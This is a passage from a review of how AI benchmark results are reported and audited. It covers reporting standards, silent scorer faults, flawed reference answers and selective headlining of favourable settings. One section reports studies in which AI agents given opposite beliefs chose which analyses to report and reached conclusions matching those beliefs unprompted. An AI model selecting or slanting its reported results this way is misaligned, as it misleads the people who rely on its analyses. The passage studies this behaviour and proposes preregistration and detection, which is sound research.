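These averages describe twelve papers, not the whole field. Moghadasi and Ghaderi designed the categories themselves, and a single person scored each paper in one pass. They acknowledge that another scorer could reasonably raise or lower two or three of the marks. For two of the agent benchmarks, the scorer used only the abstract and the code page, because an online conversion of the paper had failed.

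Some of the marks also look inconsistent. MBPP received full credit for cost because its paper reported the computing used for training, but SWE-bench received none for similar information. Without the cost category and the agent-only category, the mean is 0.48 for the agent benchmarks and 0.71 for the older ones, so the gap doesn't depend on those two categories. Moghadasi and Ghaderi suggest that the agent-only category pulled the agent papers' average down, but by their own figures, removing that category lowers the average slightly, to 0.36.

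The study also covers only papers that introduced benchmarks, many of them several years old. Some later work, such as the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, reports cost more openly.

Other reviews have found related gaps. Reuel and colleagues examined 24 benchmarks and found that most neither reported the statistical significance of their results nor made them easy to replicate. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) scored 20 evaluation reports on leading AI systems, from both developers and outside evaluators, on a scale from 0 to 2. The average score was 0.86 overall, but only 0.35 for the category covering evaluators' access to the system and their time, money and computing power.

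Moghadasi and Ghaderi's disclosure scheme does not measure sensitivity, because every category describes how the evaluator ran the test. A paper could earn a perfect score by documenting a single setting completely, without reporting what would have happened under another reasonable one.

### What reporting standards ask for

The main reporting standards mostly ask evaluators to describe what they did, and none of those discussed here requires a full sensitivity audit.

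Reuel and colleagues' *BetterBench* has the most specific recommendation. Under its criterion on input sensitivity, a benchmark gets the full 15 points if it includes several versions of each input with the same meaning, such as reworded questions or blurred and cropped copies of an image, and explains how many there are and how its developers designed them. It gets 10 points if it includes some versions but describes them poorly, and 5 if it only mentions the problem.

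The criterion covers only a small part of a sensitivity audit. It leaves out tolerances, scoring rules and data budgets, and it doesn't require separate results for each version. A benchmark could therefore earn all 15 points while publishing only an average, which would hide the sensitivity that the versions were meant to reveal.

In January 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released draft guidance titled *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (AI 800-2). The draft describes its practices as preliminary and voluntary. According to the Princeton researchers, it discusses sensitivity analyses in its advice on designing a test. It also warns that an evaluator's statistical analysis may not account for variation caused by the prompt format or the task environment. The researchers urged NIST to go further and have evaluators report how performance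 changes when they vary the inputs and environment, and how much results on each task vary between runs.

The International Network's guidance, published in July 2026, builds on NIST's draft. It recommends recording how each change affected results, which would produce some of the material for an audit. But those records concern the search for a good setting, and an evaluator could keep them without testing whether the final conclusion holds under the alternatives. The guidance also excludes the interpretation of results. It notes that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. An audit could help support a claim of validity, but the guidance does not present one as a requirement of the code.

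Staufer and colleagues' checklist covers who carried out an evaluation, what access and resources they had, who paid them, and how readers should interpret the scores. It has no question about whether the results change with the setting, although an evaluator could mention this under limitations. Staufer and colleagues refer readers to *BetterBench* for the technical details of benchmarks.

Conference checklists can influence authors more than voluntary guidance because authors encounter them when they submit a paper. According to Moghadasi and Ghaderi, the Machine Learning Reproducibility Checklist covers the random seeds and hardware used in training and the range of training settings tried. Those details help with auditing training budgets, but not with auditing the prompts, judges or time limits used to evaluate a finished model.

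A conference could fill much of this gap by asking authors one more question: "Which reasonable evaluation settings did you test, and did any of them change your main conclusion?" Authors who had tested only one setting could say so in a sentence, without running more experiments, and readers would know that the paper offers no evidence about the others.

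## How an audit can mislead

An audit can meet every reporting standard and still give wrong results, because the software that changes the settings and scores the answers can fail without an error message. In *Auditing the Audit*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) documented such faults in their own tests of two open-weight models with about 7 billion parameters, Qwen-2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, on 200 items from each of five safety benchmarks.

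They altered every item's format, its wording and the property the benchmark tests. On most benchmarks, a good score should react to the last change and ignore the other two, so they calculated a ratio:

selectivity = (average change in score when the tested property changes) / (average change from format or from wording, whichever is larger).

XSTest checks whether a model refuses unsafe requests without refusing safe ones. Qwen's score changed by 0.817 on average when a request changed from safe to unsafe or the reverse, and by 0.140 when only the format or wording changed, a ratio of 5.8.

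### Five faults and their signs

An audit can mistake a change that never reached the scorer for perfect robustness, and the usual sign is an effect of exactly zero. In one case, the software relabelled the answer options, but the scorer built its prompts with separate code that ignored the new labels. On TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions) and BBQ (questions that invite social stereotypes), every label change left the scorer's prompt identical to the original. A check of the older prompt-building code would have missed almost all of these failures, because only 0.2% and 1.8% of the label changes left that code's prompts identical.

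On TruthfulQA, the answer extractor could parse only 44% of Qwen's outputs and marked the rest wrong. When a new format changed Qwen's phrasing, it also changed how many answers the extractor could parse, so the audit partly measured the extractor. A low share of parsable answers, or one that varies between settings, is a sign of this problem. Hua and colleagues found similar effects of rigid scoring on several other benchmarks.

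Li and colleagues also found three places where their scoring departed from a benchmark's rules:

- CrowS-Pairs contrasts a stereotyped sentence with a less stereotyped one. The software treated the stereotyped sentence as correct, so Mistral's score of 99% looked like near-perfect fairness when it meant the opposite.
- One version of TruthfulQA lists the correct answers first. Qwen scored 100% on it in an early run, which a mere preference for the first option could explain.
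- On ToxiGen, a test of recognising toxic statements, the scorer looked for two words among the model's 50 most probable next tokens. Usually neither was there, so it fell back on the more common category. Format and wording then had no effect at all. The team had introduced this fault while repairing the label changes, and noticed it only by inspecting the stored probabilities.

Another fault was that the early software's bootstrap resampled the original and altered versions of each item separately instead of keeping them together. This usually makes the uncertainty intervals too wide, so a real effect can look like chance. The evidence for this fault is the weakest of the five. It comes from a third model, later dropped from the study, whose ratio of about 9.5 had an interval 26.4 wide, and there is no corrected interval to compare it with. Readers have reason to be wary of a paper that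 compares settings without saying that it paired the items.

The fifth problem was that the same ratio can mean different things. On BBQ, a fair model should give the same answer when the question names a different social group, so the ideal ratio is close to zero. On most of the other benchmarks, a ratio of zero would be a bad sign. Qwen's ratio on BBQ was exactly zero, but it answered only 34% of the questions correctly, about what guessing among three options would achieve. The ratio cannot show whether Qwen was fair or had failed to understand the questions. Ranking all the benchmarks together by such a ratio is a sign that an audit has overlooked this problem.

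### Six checks and ten results

Li and colleagues then proposed six checks that a result should pass before anyone relies on it.

| Check | Condition | Status in the study |
|---|---|---|
| Changes reach the scorer | Fewer than 20% leave its input identical, and any text-searching extractor reads at least 95% of outputs | Partly in place |
| Better than guessing | The original score beats a trivial baseline by at least two standard errors | In place |
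| Usable ratio | Format or wording changes the score by at least 0.02 | In place |
| Paired uncertainty | Resampling keeps all versions of an item together | In place |
| Desired response | The report states whether the score should change or stay the same | Proposed |
| Tested repairs | Each scoring fix comes with an inspection of outputs and a test that fails on the old code | Proposed |

They sorted the ten pairs of model and benchmark by the first problem that applied.

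| Outcome | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Ineligible, because the audit did not suit the benchmark | CrowS-Pairs with both models, BBQ with Mistral |
| Failed a numerical check | BBQ with Qwen, XSTest with Mistral |
| Scorer not validated | ToxiGen with both models, XSTest with Qwen |
| Exploratory | TruthfulQA with both models |
| Confirmatory | None |

To be confirmatory, a pair had to pass all six checks, but two of the checks were still proposals, so no pair could have qualified. The count of zero confirmatory pairs is therefore no evidence against the benchmarks. Seven of the ten verdicts changed after the repairs, which is more informative, although this reflects the combined effect of several fixes.

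Even the two exploratory results look suspicious. Qwen answered 48.5% of the original TruthfulQA questions correctly. When the team reversed what a question asked, the correctness of Qwen's answer flipped in all three versions of all 200 items. Mistral's results show the same complete flip. A model that repeated its old answers while the answer key reversed would produce this pattern. Finding out whether that happened would require checking the stored answers.

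The study covers one team's code, two small models and one prompt template, so it cannot show how common these faults are. Li and colleagues deliberately listed only faults that they had encountered and that readers could not detect from the reported numbers alone. They also chose the thresholds for convenience. Their most useful request, which takes little effort, is that auditors publish a log of every fault they find, including what the wrong number looked like, how much the repair changed it and whether an earlier repair had caused the fault.

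### Headlining the best setting

Even when the software works, an author can run many settings and put the most flattering result in the abstract. Simson, Pfisterer and Kern (2024) called a version of this "fairness hacking" in *One Model Many Scores*. They trained 61,440 models to predict who has public health insurance in the US, then measured the fairness of each in 28 ways. Their measure compares error rates between racial groups and runs from 0 (equal) to 1 (as unequal as possible). The 28 ways combine two options for grouping people, two for excluding small groups, and seven for the population tested, such as everyone or only residents of Los Angeles.

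For 94.51% of the models, the measure varied by at least 0.9 when only the evaluation changed. One model with a typical amount of variation scored 0.638 on the full test data with every group compared separately, but 0, a perfect score, under a different evaluation choice.

Those figures probably overstate what an author could get past a careful reviewer. Simson and colleagues strongly discourage excluding groups. The smallest group also made up only about 0.01% of the data, so its error rate could depend on a handful of people and vary widely by chance. Still, a reader who saw only the perfect score could not know about the others. Simson and colleagues propose publishing the results of all 28 evaluations.

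AI agents have made this kind of search very cheap. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) gave agents the same data and question but opposite beliefs, for example about whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state. Each agent fitted 100 statistical models in ten rounds and chose one to report. The agents' conclusions tended to match their assigned beliefs, although nobody told them to reach a particular result. The two sides' results were nearly identical at first but diverged as the agents chose what to try next, and the final selection widened the gap. A run took about 15 minutes and cost $1.68. An AI reviewer found no major error in 86% of the 160 reports. Human experts checked a sample of 40, and most of them approved 78% of those reports.

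Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, found a weaker effect of beliefs alone. In nearly 5,000 runs on three datasets, the share of analyses supporting a hypothesis differed by 34 to 66 percentage points between agents told that it was implausible and agents urged to search for support. Telling agents only that the hypothesis was plausible made a modest difference. This result differs from that of Miao and colleagues, possibly because they required every agent to produce 100 candidates, which gave each agent more to choose from. An AI reviewer rejected 57% of the runs by the agents most strongly urged to find support, but the analyses it accepted still leaned the same way. Bertran and colleagues therefore want authors to publish their prompts along with their code and data.

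These experiments concern data analysis, but an agent could search benchmark settings in the same way. The basic defence, as with a rigged grid, is to fix the settings in advance, including the reference setting, and publish them all. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) adds a stricter defence for research that uses a language model to label data. The researcher registers the whole procedure, then runs it on the first suitable model released afterwards, so nobody could have tuned the procedure to that model.

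They tested this on two tasks with no real effect to find, and looked for settings that appeared to show one. The false result disappeared on the next model in 17 of 23 cases on one task and 32 of 44 on the other. Chance may explain much of the second figure. A model guessing on 100 items would cross their 53% threshold about 31% of the time, so roughly 69% of lucky results would disappear on a second try. The method is partly meant to remove lucky results, but the experiment is weaker evidence that it guards against prompts that bias most models in the same direction.

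A benchmark auditor can't replace the model whose score is in question, but can fix all the settings and then use the next suitable judge to be released. The median wait for one in the study would have been about ten days.

Miao and colleagues offer a way to detect a selected result afterwards. Their *m*-value shows how extreme a reported result is among the defensible analyses. For a reported result *t*₀,

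*m* = 2 × the smaller of (share of analyses with results ≤ *t*₀) and (share with results ≥ *t*₀).

Suppose a paper reports that system A leads by 5 points, and 6 of 400 reasonable settings give a lead at least that large. Then *m* = 2 × 6/400 = 0.03, so the paper has reported an unusually favourable setting. Miao and colleagues found that 13.5% of human researchers' analyses of the immigration question had an *m*-value below 0.05, compared with the 5% expected from typical choices.

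A result with a small *m*-value may still be correct, because the best analysis can be the unusual one when most of the alternatives are poor. The method also needs a large grid. With 16 settings, the lowest possible *m*-value is 2/16, or 0.125, and reaching 0.05 takes at least 40 settings.

### Showing only the stable parameters

An author can publish every setting and still mislead by never varying the parameter that matters. Gao and Xiao (2026), in *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research*, used AI agents to re-estimate the main claims of 324 finance papers. For 16% of the 306 claims that reported a directional effect, there was a single choice where the claim held in at least half of the analyses under one option and in no more than a tenth under another. An audit that didn't vary that choice would have made the claim look far more secure. *When AI Analysts Disagree*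 (2026) reports a similar pattern among 150 agents studying stock-market data, where one choice could account for nearly all the differences in their estimates.

Gao and Xiao's agents also listed the four to six choices that most threatened each claim. In 42% of cases, the papers didn't mention them. The papers' authors may never have thought of those choices, and the agents may have misjudged some of the risks, so the omissions don't prove concealment. But they support the argument by Thomas and colleagues that stability across checks the author chose is not a safeguard.

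Readers are unlikely to think of missing alternatives themselves. In *Agentic Path Maps*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif and colleagues (2026) showed AI-generated data analyses to 48 people, who rarely suggested specific alternatives. Participants who saw several analyses relied less on an extreme result than those who saw only one. A sample of three provided most of the benefit of showing nine, so even a short paper has room for some alternatives.

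To keep an audit from misleading readers, someone other than the auditor should list the parameters most likely to overturn the claim before anyone sees the results. The auditor then tests them or reports them as untested. Gao and Xiao separated these roles by having one agent fix the grid before any agent estimated an alternative. Authors can also leave out whole benchmarks. *GardenBench* (2026) describes how developers can publish the benchmarks on which their models do well and keep weaker results private. A release should therefore name every benchmark the developer ran.

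Gao and Xiao warn that if referees expect a result to pass every check, authors have a reason to report only the checks it passes.

### A stable score can be wrong

If every setting in an audit uses the same faulty reference answers, the audit will reproduce the error each time. In RuleArena Tax, models calculate what a taxpayer owes. One line of the tax form requires a negative result to be entered as zero, but the benchmark's reference program kept the negative number. Xiao and Cai corrected this line, which changed 27 of the 300 reference answers. Rescoring the existing model outputs against the corrected answers cut Haiku 5.5's lead over Gemma 4 31B from 14 questions to 4.

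A faulty scorer can have an even larger effect. In a tax task from the benchmark LegalBench, the scorer deleted decimal points, so it read $259,487.13 as $25,948,713. It accepted only 8 or 9 of 96 answers from each of three models. After Xiao and Cai fixed the scorer, it accepted between 87 and 91 of the same answers for each model. An auditor who tried several prompts might have got very low scores every time and concluded that the models were reliably bad at tax. A prompt asking for whole dollars would have exposed the fault.

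In February 2026, OpenAI explained why it had stopped using SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark it had created with three experts reviewing each problem. It had examined 138 of the 500 problems, chosen because its models often failed them. OpenAI reported that at least 59.4% of those, or about 16% of the whole benchmark, had tests that rejected correct solutions. It also found that models had trained on some of the solutions. A model that remembers a published solution may reproduce it under every prompt and time limit, so its score can stay stable even if it couldn't solve the problem without having seen the answer.

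To catch these errors, an auditor has to check the reference answers and the scorer directly. A good place to start is items where several strong models agree with one another but not with the reference. The auditor can also test the scorer on answers known to be right or wrong. Xiao and Cai did this with an office task that asks an agent to tell managers whether their equipment budgets are sufficient. Replies with the right totals but the wrong verdict still received full marks.

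### A sensitive score can be right

The opposite mistake is to dismiss every large change as noise. In an invented example, systems A and B attempt 200 tasks. A solves 120 with either a 10-minute or a 60-minute limit, while B solves 80 with 10 minutes and 150 with 60. B's score may rise by 35 points because it can do long tasks that A can't, not because it is unreliable. Averaging the two limits would put A ahead, 60% to 57.5%, and hide the most useful result, which is that B solves more tasks than A when given 60 minutes.

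Comparing results task by task can help distinguish ability from noise. If B solves 72 new tasks under the longer limit and fails only 2 that it solved before, the change is almost entirely in one direction, whereas reruns at the same limit might gain 15 tasks and lose 14. The auditor should also check that B was still making progress when the shorter limit stopped it.

Sensitivity to a prompt can be just as informative. Xiao and Cai gave three models 69 bankruptcy problems, along with intermediate figures from the benchmark, some of which were too low. Haiku 5.5 gave 50 acceptable answers, compared with 66 for GPT-6 Luna and 65 for Gemma. Without the figures, all three got 69. Of Haiku's 19 failures, 16 were among the 19 problems where Xiao and Cai had worked out beforehand that trusting the figures would change the answer. Haiku apparently relied more on the figures it was given, which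 matters to anyone who asks it to continue someone else's work. (Each model answered only once per problem, so the small gap between Luna and Gemma means little.)

### Checks to make from a published paper

Simple arithmetic sometimes reveals an error. Hua and colleagues report that one model's accuracy varied by 0.17, or 17 points, across 12 prompts, with a standard deviation of half a point. If two of 12 scores are 17 points apart, the standard deviation must be at least 3.5 points, so one of the figures is wrong. A second judge model gave almost the same standard deviation, so the error is most likely a misplaced decimal point in the range, which would not affect their conclusion.

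The other checks require only the paper and its appendices.

| Question for the paper | Failure it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Does any change have an effect of exactly zero? | The change never reached the scorer |
| What share of answers could the scorer read in each setting? | The extractor is causing the sensitivity |
| Does the scoring follow the benchmark's own rules, and is any score suspiciously perfect? | Reversed or distorted scoring |
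| Did the auditor keep all versions of an item together when calculating uncertainty? | Broken pairing |
| Should a good system's score change or stay the same? | A measure that penalises the desired result |
| Did the authors choose the headline setting in advance and publish all the others? | Headlining the best setting |
| Which parameter could most easily overturn the claim, and did anyone vary it? | Showing only stable parameters |
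| Did anyone check the reference answers and look for leaked items? | A score that is stably wrong |
| Do the gains from extra time or tokens come from attempts that the old limit cut off? | Real ability mistaken for noise |
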